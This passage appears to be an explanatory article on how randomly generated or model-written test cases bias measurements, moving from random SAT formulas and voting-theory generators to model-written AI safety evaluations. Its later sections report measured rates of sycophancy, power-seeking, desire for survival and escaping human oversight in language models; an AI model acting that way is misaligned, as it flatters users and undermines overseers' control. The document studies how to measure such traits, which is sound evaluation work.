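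The pairs keep a model from gaining by always giving the same answer, but they come from an unusual part of the distribution. Zhang and colleagues generated formulas at ratios of 3.5 to 4.0, where most large formulas are satisfiable, and kept only the unsatisfiable ones. GPT-5's score fell to 35% at 50 variables, but that score covers only the runs that finished before the time limit, about a fifth of the total. If the formulas in the unfinished runs were harder, 35% overstates how well GPT-5 would have done on the full set.

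## Random elections and preferences

Researchers who study voting methods also use random test cases, and their standard generator makes one defect far more common than it is in real elections. Here each test case x is a whole election, and f(x) is 1 if the election has the defect and 0 otherwise.

### Majority cycles

In a ranked election, each voter puts the candidates in order of preference. One way to pick a winner is to compare the candidates in pairs. Candidate A beats candidate B if more voters rank A above B than B above A. A candidate who beats all the others is the *Condorcet winner*.

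Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a *majority cycle*. Whoever wins, a majority would have preferred someone else. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) describes the risk of cycles as one of the two main arguments against electing Condorcet winners in practice.

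Many estimates of that risk come from the *impartial culture*, a generator that draws each voter's ranking independently and gives every order the same probability. Three candidates can be ranked in six orders, so three voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold the three rankings above, one each, or the reverses of those three. The voters can divide each set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 outcomes, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

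With many voters, the rate of cycles rises to about 8.8%. Under the impartial culture, a voter who ranks A above B also ranks A above C two thirds of the time, so A's margins over B and C have a correlation of 1/3. In a large electorate the two margins follow a joint normal distribution, and the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304. Each of the three candidates has this chance of being the Condorcet winner, so 91.2% of elections have one and the rest have a cycle.

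With more candidates, the top candidate is more likely to lose to at least one other. By the same calculation, 17.5% of large elections with four candidates have no Condorcet winner, and the share rises to 37% with seven. It reaches 68% with 20 candidates in simulations reported on *Condorcet cycles*, a page by advocates of a rival voting method, and in theory it approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows.

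### The impartial culture as a worst case

Cycles seemed much rarer in practice, so some researchers tried to make the generator more realistic. Jones and colleagues allowed voters to rank candidates as equal, and the rate of cycles for three candidates and about a million voters fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. They argued that these more realistic preferences explained why cycles are rare. But Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that nearly any change to the generator, realistic or not, would have lowered the rate.

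Their theorem covers three candidates and voters drawn independently from a fixed population, whose members may be indifferent between candidates. It also requires the population's own majority preferences to be consistent, meaning that if A at least ties with B, and B at least ties with C, then A at least ties with C. Under these conditions, no population gives a higher probability of a cycle than the impartial culture in the limit of many voters. Adding people who are indifferent among all three candidates makes no difference.

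The first step of the proof shows that cycles can persist in large samples only if all three pairs of candidates tie exactly in the population. If more people prefer A to B than B to A, consistency requires that A is also ahead of C, or that C is also ahead of B. Either way, one candidate is ahead of both others or behind both others. A large enough sample will almost surely reproduce that result, which rules out a cycle. The second step shows that, among populations in which every pair ties, an even spread over the six strict rankings produces the most cycles.

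Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that the theorem extends to more than three candidates, and it can fail for a fixed number of voters. In a version of their counterexample, 50.02% of the population ranks the candidates A, B, C, while 24.99% ranks them C, A, B and 24.99% ranks them B, C, A. A is barely ahead of C, and a sample of 1,001 voters reverses that lead about 49% of the time, which creates a cycle. With 100 million voters, the chance is about 3 in 100,000.

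If any departure from the impartial culture lowers the cycle rate in large electorates, a lower rate is weak evidence that a new generator resembles real voters. The fall from 8.8% to 5.6% therefore does not show that Jones and colleagues' generator is more realistic, although it may be.

List (2001) showed in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* that the 8.8% figure is unstable. Suppose one sixth of a population holds each ranking, and then one percentage point of the population switches from C, A, B to A, B, C. Candidate C now trails both A and B by 49% to 51%. With 100,000 voters, the chance of a cycle is below one in a billion, and it tends to zero as the electorate grows.

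A different small change has the opposite effect. If the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each gain a point at the expense of their reverses, the population itself has a cycle, and the probability of a cycle tends to one. List considers this less typical because it requires three separate imbalances to point the same way. A large sample from the impartial culture is a small departure from an even spread in a random direction, and the earlier calculation found that 8.8% of such samples have a cycle. A small change to the population in a random direction would therefore send the probability to one roughly 8.8% of the time and to zero otherwise.

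### Cycles in real ballots

Most real elections have a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in three collections of public elections, nearly all of them political.

| | Elections | Average number of candidates | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 0% |

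Under the impartial culture, the figure for seven candidates is 37%, about 28 times the Scottish rate. But cycles do occur in real elections. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Most countries do not use ranked ballots in national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella reconstructed voters' rankings from surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Among 253 elections in 59 countries, they found one in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of the 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates in the data, five had a cycle, compared with about 710 expected at the impartial culture's rate.

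Barbaro and Kurella attribute the difference to ideology. If voters judge parties mainly by their distance on a left-right scale, few will rank the middle of three parties last, and cycles become unlikely. They tested whether each party's or candidate's positions in voters' rankings were consistent with uniform random ordering, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429. However, they also cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections. In most of those elections, no party strictly beat all the others, although at least one party in every election lost to none.

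The rates also depend on which real rankings a researcher uses. Todd and Volić found no Condorcet winner in 26% of 22,309 internet polls. Ties probably account for some of the missing winners, because the polls were small: those that did have a winner averaged only 33 ballots and nine options. In a varied collection of real rankings, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases overall but in only 37% of those that rank cities. A method that works well for choosing a mayor may therefore run into cycles or ties much more often when combining rankings of cities.

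A generator can also match one feature of real elections and miss others. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) compared several random models with real elections on four kinds of voting paradox, and no model came close to the real rates on all four. Many real voters rank only some of the candidates, but a model in which every voter ranks every candidate generally gave more accurate rates than a version that allowed partial ballots.

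### Three meanings of "uniform"

A generator can only be uniform over a particular list of possibilities, and there is more than one reasonable way to draw up that list. The impartial culture can seem neutral because it treats all rankings alike, but its uniformity depends on the choice of list.

The impartial culture counts ballots voter by voter, so it matters who cast which one. The *impartial anonymous culture* ignores who voted for what. It gives the same probability to every *voting situation*, which is a tally of how many voters chose each ranking. The *impartial anonymous and neutral culture* also ignores the candidates' names, so it counts two situations as one if renaming the candidates turns the first into the second. With three voters and three candidates, the three generators give different cycle rates:

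| Generator | Equally likely possibilities | Possibilities with a cycle | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 216 sets of ballots | 12 | 5.6% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 56 voting situations | 2 | 3.6% |
| Impartial anonymous and neutral culture | 10 situations up to renaming | 1 | 10% |

Under the impartial culture, a cyclic situation is six times as likely as a unanimous one, because there are six ways to assign three different rankings to three voters but only one way to give them all the same ranking. The anonymous culture makes the two situations equally likely, which lowers the cycle rate.

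Ignoring the candidates' names raises the probability of a cycle again. Situations that differ only in those names form one group, and there are ten groups. Renaming the candidates usually turns one situation into five others, so nine of the groups contain six situations each. The cyclic group contains only two, since renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves a cyclic situation unchanged. Because every group is equally likely, each cyclic situation has three times the probability of any other.

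The gap narrows in large electorates but does not disappear. For three candidates and many voters, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a cycle rate of 1/16, or 6.25%, for the anonymous culture, compared with 8.8% for the impartial culture. The rate also tends to 1/16 in the version that ignores candidates' names, because renaming the candidates changes almost every large tally.

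The same ambiguity affects generators with more structure. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as left to right, so that on each side of a voter's favourite, the voter prefers closer candidates to more distant ones. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to draw such rankings. Walsh's method makes every single-peaked ranking equally likely. Conitzer's method picks a favourite, with every candidate equally likely, then fills in the rest by repeatedly tossing a coin to choose between the next candidate to the left and the next to the right.

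With three candidates, four rankings are single-peaked, and two of them put the middle candidate first. Half the voters therefore favour that candidate under Walsh's generator, compared with a third under Conitzer's. With 11 candidates, the leftmost candidate is the favourite of one voter in 1,024 under Walsh's generator and one in 11 under Conitzer's. A researcher could describe either sample as random single-peaked votes, so Boehmer and colleagues recommend using both.

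### How much voters agree

The *Mallows model* lets the experimenter set how much voters agree. It starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it in *swap distance*, the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. A ranking at swap distance k from the central ranking has probability proportional to φ^k, where φ is a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 every voter casts the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model is the impartial culture.

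The meaning of the dispersion parameter φ changes with the number of candidates. The table compares the average swap distance from the centre at φ = 0.5 with the average under the impartial culture. The last column gives the value of φ that produces half the impartial culture's distance.

| Candidates | Distance at φ = 0.5 | Distance under impartial culture | Ratio | φ needed for a ratio of one half |
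|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 22.5 | 32% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 97 | 2,475 | 4% | 0.95 |

At φ = 0.5, voters disagree a good deal about three candidates but are close to unanimous about 100. With φ fixed and more than a few candidates, each extra candidate adds about φ/(1 − φ) disagreements with the central ranking, or about one at φ = 0.5. The number of candidate pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so the share of pairs in dispute falls.

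An experimenter who holds φ at 0.5 and adds candidates therefore also makes the voters agree more. If a voting rule then performs better, the greater agreement may be the cause. Testing evenly spaced values of φ does not solve the problem. Boehmer and colleagues note that with many candidates, values below about 0.8 all produce fairly similar votes, so most of the test would consist of elections with little disagreement.

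In the normalized version, the experimenter sets a number r between 0 and 1 instead of setting φ directly. For m candidates, φ is the value that makes the average swap distance r × m(m − 1)/4. The impartial culture's average is m(m − 1)/4, because there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs and a random ranking reverses half of them on average. Setting r = 0.5 therefore gives half the impartial culture's average swap distance for any number of candidates, though other features of the elections may still change as m grows.

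### Conditional preferences

Preferences can also depend on circumstances. Someone may prefer cycling to table tennis in fair weather but the reverse in the rain. A conditional preference network (*CP-net*) records such preferences compactly. It has a graph with arrows showing which variables affect the preferences for others, such as an arrow from weather to activity in this example. Each variable also has a table that ranks its values for each combination of values of the variables it depends on.

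Programs that reason about CP-nets need test cases, but no collections of real CP-nets exist. The obvious generator draws a random graph and fills in the tables by tossing coins. *Generating CP-nets Uniformly at Random* (Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2016) showed that this method gives some CP-nets a much higher probability than others.

In a chain of five variables with two values each, every variable after the first depends only on the one before it, and there are 2^5 = 32 ways to fill in the tables so that every arrow has an effect. In a star of the same size, one variable depends on the other four. Its table has 16 rows, which can be filled in 64,594 ways so that all four arrows have an effect. The other four variables have two possible tables each, which brings the total to 1,033,504 CP-nets.

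If a generator produces the two graphs equally often, each chain-shaped CP-net is about 32,000 times as likely as each star-shaped one. The obvious generator produces a given star 24 times as often as a given chain, because there are fewer ways to label a star. This partly offsets the difference, but if the generator redraws any table in which an arrow has no effect, each chain-shaped CP-net is still over 1,300 times as likely as each star-shaped one.

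A generator that does not redraw those tables can also distort comparisons between CP-nets. Suppose a researcher compares two-variable CP-nets with and without an arrow to learn whether an algorithm slows down as arrows are added. In *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets* (2017), Allen and colleagues point out that coin tosses make the arrow meaningless in half of the CP-nets that have one. Those CP-nets express the same preferences as ones without an arrow, so the experiment will understate any difference. Allen and colleagues include their own earlier work among the studies with a biased generator, and note that most other studies did not explain how they generated their CP-nets.

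Their solution is an algorithm that builds the graph one set of arrows at a time, choosing each set with a probability proportional to the number of complete CP-nets that could follow from it. It redraws any table in which an arrow has no effect. Every CP-net within the chosen limits is then equally likely, and the program can generate thousands per second.

Uniform sampling makes it possible to estimate averages over all CP-nets, but users may care about a different average. Complicated graphs allow many more tables than simple ones, so they dominate a uniform sample. With three values per variable, the chain has 7,776 CP-nets and the star about 10^66, so a uniform sample would practically never include a chain. If people's preferences mostly depend on one or two things at a time, the biased generator could be closer to real use than the uniform one, but nobody can check this without real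 CP-nets for comparison.

### Searching for hard manipulation problems

Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule allows this under weak assumptions, such as at least three candidates and no dictator. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that some rules might still be safe in practice because working out the right lie would take too much computation.

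Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next choice, until someone has a majority. It looked promising against manipulation because finding a successful lie is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard in the worst case as satisfiability. In *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, Walsh (2009) tested whether typical cases are hard too, and whether they include a hard region like the one in random 3-SAT.

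In these experiments, one manipulator knew everyone else's ballot and wanted a chosen candidate to win. With ballots from the impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, the chance of success fell smoothly as candidates were added, and no region of hard cases appeared. The search grew by a factor of about 1.008 per candidate, compared with 1.62 in the worst-case bound. Over 128 candidates, that is growth by a factor of about 2.8, compared with more than 10^26 under the bound.

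Independent votes might have made the problem unusually easy, so Walsh also drew ballots from an *urn model*. The urn starts with one copy of each ranking, and each ballot drawn is put back with extra copies, so later voters tend to agree with earlier ones. Adding one extra copy each time gives the impartial anonymous culture. Walsh added enough copies that the second voter matched the first about half the time, and manipulation was still easy to compute.

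It was also easy with real votes, but there were few of them. One set contained rankings of 32 spacecraft trajectories by ten teams of NASA scientists, and the other contained ten votes on three candidates for a university job. To simulate elections with up to 128 voters and candidates, Walsh drew repeatedly from each set's ten ballots and duplicated candidates. The results are weak evidence about large elections with more varied opinions.

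In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Walsh did find hard cases for a simpler rule. Each voter vetoes one of three candidates, some votes carry more weight than others, and the candidate with the lowest total veto weight wins. A coalition of m manipulators tries to elect its favourite after n others have voted. With independent random votes, its chance of success rises smoothly with m/√n and is close to 1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n), which gives one third with no manipulators and about 75% when m equals √n. Working out whether the coalition could succeed stayed easy throughout, because random votes rarely leave the race so close that the result depends on exactly how the coalition divides its vetoes.

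To find hard cases, Walsh arranged a "hung" election. All the other voters veto the coalition's favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight. The coalition can win only by splitting its vetoes into two groups of equal weight, one against each rival. As the range of possible weights grows, the chance that such a split exists changes abruptly, and the problem becomes hard to compute around that point. But adding a single random voter with about as much weight as a manipulator made the problem easy again.

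*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) later proved that the transition is smooth for a broad class of voting rules, including both of these, when voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution. The proof does not cover the hung election, because its votes are not independent. These studies suggest that computing a manipulation is usually easy, but they cannot show how often real elections come close to the exceptions.

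### What election researchers use

Boehmer and colleagues reviewed 163 papers with election experiments from three major AI conferences, nearly all published between 2010 and 2023. Of the 130 that studied ranked elections, 62.3% used only synthetic data and 13.8% used only real data. The most popular real dataset was a survey of sushi preferences.

The impartial culture appeared in more than half of the 130 papers, and 16.2% used nothing else. Boehmer and colleagues call it highly unrealistic but useful as a common yardstick. It has no parameters, so every experiment that uses it samples from the same distribution, which lets readers compare results across papers.

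Boehmer and colleagues advise researchers to use several sources of elections, chosen to suit their goal. A researcher who wants to know what can happen should cover as many kinds of election as possible, including unrealistic ones. One who wants to know how a voting rule will perform in a particular setting should choose generators whose elections resemble data from that setting. For realistic elections in general, Boehmer and colleagues suggest the Mallows model, urn models with fairly little copying, and models that place voters and candidates as points in a space with two or more dimensions.

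The sources also need to differ in a way that affects the result. In the veto experiments, Walsh changed the distribution of the voters' weights from uniform to normal and got almost exactly the same curve. Both versions assumed independent votes, and the hard cases appeared only when Walsh dropped that assumption.

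## Safety questions written by language models

A random procedure can generate a formula or an election, but not a question about whether an AI system would accept being shut down. Since about 2022, evaluators have increasingly had language models write such questions. A test case x is then a question or a short story, and f(x) is the chance that the tested model gives the answer that counts as a sign of some trait, such as a desire for power.

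Nobody has a formula for the test distribution Q of such a generator. Researchers therefore study its bias by comparing its test with a second test of the same trait, written by a person or another model. If a model's rates on the two tests differ by more than sampling noise, at least one test misestimates the model's rate on the target distribution, but researchers can't tell which from the difference alone.

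### How Anthropic built 154 test sets

In 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made 154 test sets on personality, politics, ethics, social bias and the risks of advanced AI (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2023). In 133 of these sets, the tested model accepts or rejects statements.

To test for a trait, the researchers described a person who has it and asked one of Anthropic's chat assistants to list statements that this person would agree with but others would not. They swapped "agree" and "disagree" in the request to get statements the person would reject. The assistant generated 5,000 statements of each kind. To get more varied statements, the researchers used a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

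A second model then estimated whether the described person would agree with each statement. It was a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people will find more helpful. Perez and colleagues kept only the statements whose labels this model was most confident about, at most 500 of each kind, and discarded at least 90% of what the first model had written. The finished test asks a model whether it would say each statement, and the model's score is the share of its answers that match the described person's.

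Crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, checked at least 100 items from each set. For the 133 sets of statements, they gave an average relevance rating of 4.4 out of 5, and at least two of the three workers on each item agreed with the label for 95.5% of the statements they checked. Across the whole project, agreement with the labels ranged from 90% to 100%.

### What each step lets through

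The writing prompt favours statements that set a person apart, but the language model writing them can miss what makes that person distinctive. When asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, it often wrote ones that nearly everybody would reject, such as support for slavery. If every statement in the "disagree" half were like this, a model with ordinary views that answered the other half at random would score 75% for agreeing with Parfit.

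The filter removes subtle statements as well as mislabelled ones. Perez and colleagues noticed that it sometimes picked prototypical examples, and crowdworkers remarked that most items tested strong versions of a trait. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 "agree" statements are blatant and 4,000 are subtle, and that the filter keeps 400 blatant ones and 100 subtle ones. If a model accepts 5% of the blatant statements and 30% of the subtle ones, its overall acceptance rate is 25% before filtering and 10% after. The filter will lower the measured rate in this way for any model that has learned to avoid only the obvious cases.

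Measured rates can also be wrong because some models answer yes to almost anything, just as most of the models tested on random 3-SAT classified almost every formula as satisfiable. To keep this bias from being mistaken for the trait being tested, a test set can include equal numbers of statements that a model with the trait would agree with and disagree with. A model that always answers yes then scores 50% whatever the trait.

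The crowdworkers judged statements one at a time and saw only those that had passed the filter. A set can cover only a small part of the trait even when every item in it is relevant, clear and correctly labelled. High label agreement is therefore good evidence that the items are valid, but very weak evidence that Q is close to any target distribution.

For one subject, a human-written test already existed: Winogender, a set of 60 sentences, each with a blank for the pronoun of someone with a stated occupation. It measures how closely a model's guesses follow the actual share of women in each job. Perez and colleagues spent 40 hours developing a chain of prompts and filters that produced about 3,000 similar sentences. For all but the smallest model, the correlation on the new set fell within the 95% confidence interval from the old one. That is reassuring, but a correlation of 0.5 measured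 on 60 points has an interval from about 0.28 to 0.67, so the comparison could have missed a considerable bias.

### An attempted replication

Three of the sets test for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own views back to them. The model wrote biographies of imaginary users, and the researchers placed these before survey questions on which people disagree. Anthropic's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. The rate was similar with or without training on human feedback, which suggested that a model can be sycophantic even before this training.

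In the online discussion of the paper, a reader tried 200 to 400 of these questions on OpenAI's models. On the language-research questions, the untuned models curie and davinci agreed with the user 48% and 49% of the time, which is about chance, and code-davinci-002 did so 57% of the time. The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 reached 95% and 93%. The questions came from the same sets, so the model that wrote them cannot explain the difference. The finding about untuned models seems to hold for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's, unless the reader's set-up differed in some unnoticed way.

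Other readers objected that every question used the labels "Human" and "Assistant", so the results applied only to the assistant character those labels evoke, not to everything the model can imitate. One of the paper's authors replied that the bare labels left the assistant's character open, but conceded that they had tried only one such format. A feature that all the test cases share is part of Q, and writing thousands more questions in the same format doesn't vary it.

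The sycophancy sets are also less varied than their size suggests. The political set has 10,200 items, made by combining 600 biographies with only 17 questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of just 0.1, the correction Kaur uses for similar prompts reduces the set to the equivalent of about 167 independent items.

### Human and model questions on the same 16 traits

The sets on advanced AI risk allow a broader comparison because Anthropic also released human-written questions on the same traits. Together, the sets contain about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits, such as desire for power, desire for survival and willingness to cooperate with copies of oneself. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest.

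In 2024, researchers gave human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and counted how often each model's answer matched the trait being tested. The rates for the two kinds of question differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The largest gap was in Haiku's answers about power. It chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

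Sampling noise is too small to explain the averages. With about 500 human-written and 1,000 model-written questions per trait, two samples from the same pool would usually differ by less than about five points. The researchers also found statistically significant differences for 14 of the 16 traits. Their test used four runs of the same questions, so it accounts for randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

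The power-seeking figure is less reliable. The same researchers found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, so the harmless answer counted as the harmful one. It is unclear whether the 88% was calculated before or after a correction. If it was calculated before, and only the model-written key was wrong, the true figure is 12% and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13. That would lower Haiku's average gap by only about three points, so the general finding doesn't depend on this figure.

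The researchers also turned each question into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, then compressed the lists to two dimensions. A straight line separated the human-written questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. This separation may reflect format as well as content. For example, every human-written question ended with the word "Answer", and none of the model-written ones did.

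By the covariance formula, such a difference biases a rate only if it is related to how the model answers. The gaps in the answers are therefore stronger evidence of bias than the 99% figure, which is mainly useful for deciding where to look for a cause.

### Topic and authorship

One possible cause is that people and models wrote about different things. Let h_t and m_t be the shares of human-written and model-written questions on topic t, and let a_t and b_t be a model's rates of trait-matching answers on them. The gap between the two overall rates then splits into two sums:

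Σ h_t a_t − Σ m_t b_t = Σ (h_t − m_t) a_t + Σ m_t (a_t − b_t)

The sum with (h_t − m_t) comes from differences in the mix of topics, and the sum with (a_t − b_t) comes from differences in how people and models write about the same topic.

The mix of topics alone can produce a large gap between a model's rates on human-written and model-written questions. A test of power-seeking might include questions about whether an AI would like to be president and whether it would like to stop humans checking its code. Suppose the tested model answers yes to 90% of questions about high office and 10% of questions about escaping oversight, regardless of who wrote them. Suppose also that 20% of the human-written questions and 80% of the model-written ones are about high office, and the rest are about escaping oversight. The tested model would then answer yes to 26% of the human-written questions and 74%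 of the model-written ones.

To test this, the researchers had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, write new questions from the original definitions and examples. They used a statistical method to extract common topics from the human-written questions and instructed the model to cover them. The average gap fell to two or three points, only slightly larger than expected by chance for samples of this size. The accuracy of the linear classifier separating the two kinds of questions fell from 99% to 70%.

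A language model can therefore write questions that get nearly the same answers as human-written ones, so authorship alone does not create the gap. Topic clearly matters, since the researchers could not close the gap this far until they supplied the human topics. But they also changed the writing model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original gap was due to topic and how much to the 2022 model's clumsier prose. Giving the 2022 model the human topics would have separated the two effects.

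### Human-written questions are no gold standard

Closing the gap makes the model-written questions agree with the human-written ones, which helps only if the human-written ones are right. The researchers had GPT-4o mini grade all the questions from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and correct labels. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the crowdworkers' questions 7.2, and the examples Anthropic's researchers had written to guide the question-writing model 7.5. In the original study, crowdworkers had also rated some of the model-written questions above the human-written ones.

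The grading scale partly explains the difference. A clear question that asks for the model's preference could score 7, while higher scores were for questions that describe a realistic situation and show the preference through the model's decision. A language model may also give higher scores to prose written by other language models, though the researchers chose a grader from a different company to limit this.

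The model-written questions had faults of their own. Some answer choices ended with a note on which one to pick, and others contained stray tags. Some questions appeared more than ten times, which gives the answers to those questions extra weight. When the researchers published their improved questions, they left out the crowdworkers' topics to cover a wider range. That was reasonable, since those topics are not a target distribution either.

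GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were replaced by newer models long ago, and the gaps could be larger or smaller for current models. *EigenBench* (2025) tested models from 2025 on scenarios from different sources, although the sources differ in more than who wrote them. It scores how well a model's behaviour fits a written statement of values, in this case one about universal kindness. The scores below are Elo ratings, as in chess, and higher is better.

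| Source of scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Reddit | 1567 | 1530 | 1478 | 1468 | 1419 |
| AI risk dilemmas | 1543 | 1538 | 1433 | 1493 | 1468 |
| Open Assistant prompts | 1568 | 1460 | 1403 | 1559 | 1448 |

Gemini ranked first on all three sets, but GPT-4.1 ranked third on the Reddit questions and last on the other two sets, while Grok 4 rose from fourth to second. Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet ranked in the opposite order on the Open Assistant prompts from the other two sources, which could change a buyer's choice between them.

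The same project also scored the five models against five differently worded statements of values, this time about conservatism. The wording made little difference to the scores, and models did not appear to score better against statements they had written themselves.

### Models tested on their own questions

A model may have an advantage on test questions that it wrote itself. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-bias. It divides the model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, which corrects for difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written test. For example, if the reference models average 60% on both tests, and the model scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, its self-bias is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1.

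Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues traced this bias to three sources by varying one part of the test at a time.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes the same mistake in the answer key and in its answer | 67% | 80% |
| It writes about subjects it is good at | 18% | 11% |
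| It finds its own phrasing easier to follow | 15% | 9% |

Most of the effect thus comes from wrong answer keys. Questions about a model's values have no correct answer in this sense, so the self-bias of a safety test could be smaller, but each question still has a label for which answer shows the trait, and the writer and the tested model can make the same errors about which answer that is. In the Anthropic project, the writer and some of the tested models were the same assistant at different stages of training on human feedback, and the filter that checked the labels was the preference model used in that training. Nobody knows how much this affected the results. In the 2024 comparison, the gap was larger for Claude 3 Haiku, whose developer also made the model that wrote the questions, than for GPT-3.5, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

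The human-written test in this comparison was also biased. Some models seemed to do worse on every model-written test than on the human-written one, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to those models having seen the human-written questions during training.

Yuan and colleagues reduce self-bias by mixing generators. Several models share topics, rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. The final test draws more questions from the generators whose results agree most with those of the whole group. Across tasks and methods, this cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. When every generator had equal weight, increasing the test from 50 to 200 questions per subtask left self-bias at about 0.021, as expected of a bias rather than sampling noise. Mixing also cannot remove a bias that all the generators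 share, because their results would still agree.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) defines self-bias by rank instead of accuracy. Self-bias is a model's place in the ranking based on its own test minus its average place in the rankings based on the other models' tests. A value of −0.5 means that the model ranks half a place higher on its own test than it does on average on the others. This definition needs no human-written test, but it treats the rankings from the other models' tests as correct.

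Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, translate them into English and grade the translations. When a model both wrote the texts and graded the results, it ranked itself first on average. The researchers replaced the grader with an independent scoring program to isolate the effect of the texts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
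|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, independent program grades | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The texts account for most of GPT-4.1's self-bias but only a small part of Claude's. When the same model writes a safety test and grades the responses, the results therefore combine two biases, and using a different model only to write the test might leave the larger bias in place.

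The bias depended heavily on language. It was much weaker for translation out of English, where the models wrote their test texts in English. In a separate test with open-ended chatbot prompts, the bias was close to zero in English and Korean for Gemini and Claude, but about −0.2 in both languages for GPT-4.1. Most safety datasets are only in English, so these results suggest that self-bias in the texts is a modest problem for them and a greater one for tests in languages that models write poorly.

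A large difference in quality also outweighed the bias. All three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba. Self-bias mattered most when the strongest models ranked one another, the comparison buyers and regulators are most likely to care about.

### The same recipe with a second writer

A more direct check is to give the same instructions to another model and run both versions of the test. *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song et al., 2025) did this with a set of 13,914 stories in which two of the narrator's roles conflict, such as scientist and parent when an experiment and a sick child both need attention. GPT-4.1 wrote the original stories and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the second version. Each story sets how urgent each duty is, and the tested model says which role should come first. A model scores 0 if it always picks the role with the more urgent duty and 50 if it chooses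 at random, so lower is better.

| | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |

The ranking of the four models stayed the same, and three of the scores barely changed. Every model still did worse than random choice, because each favoured certain roles almost regardless of urgency. So the main finding does not depend on which of the two models wrote the stories.

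Shin and colleagues conclude that writing the test gives a model no advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both its own version and the one GPT-4.1 wrote. But the size of Gemini's lead suggests that there is an advantage. Gemini scored almost six points higher on its own stories, and its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 points to 7.2. That could be self-bias, or Gemini's stories could make urgency clearer in a way that only Gemini detected. The ranking stayed the same partly because Gemini was already ahead. If Gemini had started three points behind GPT-4.1, the same shift would have put it in front.

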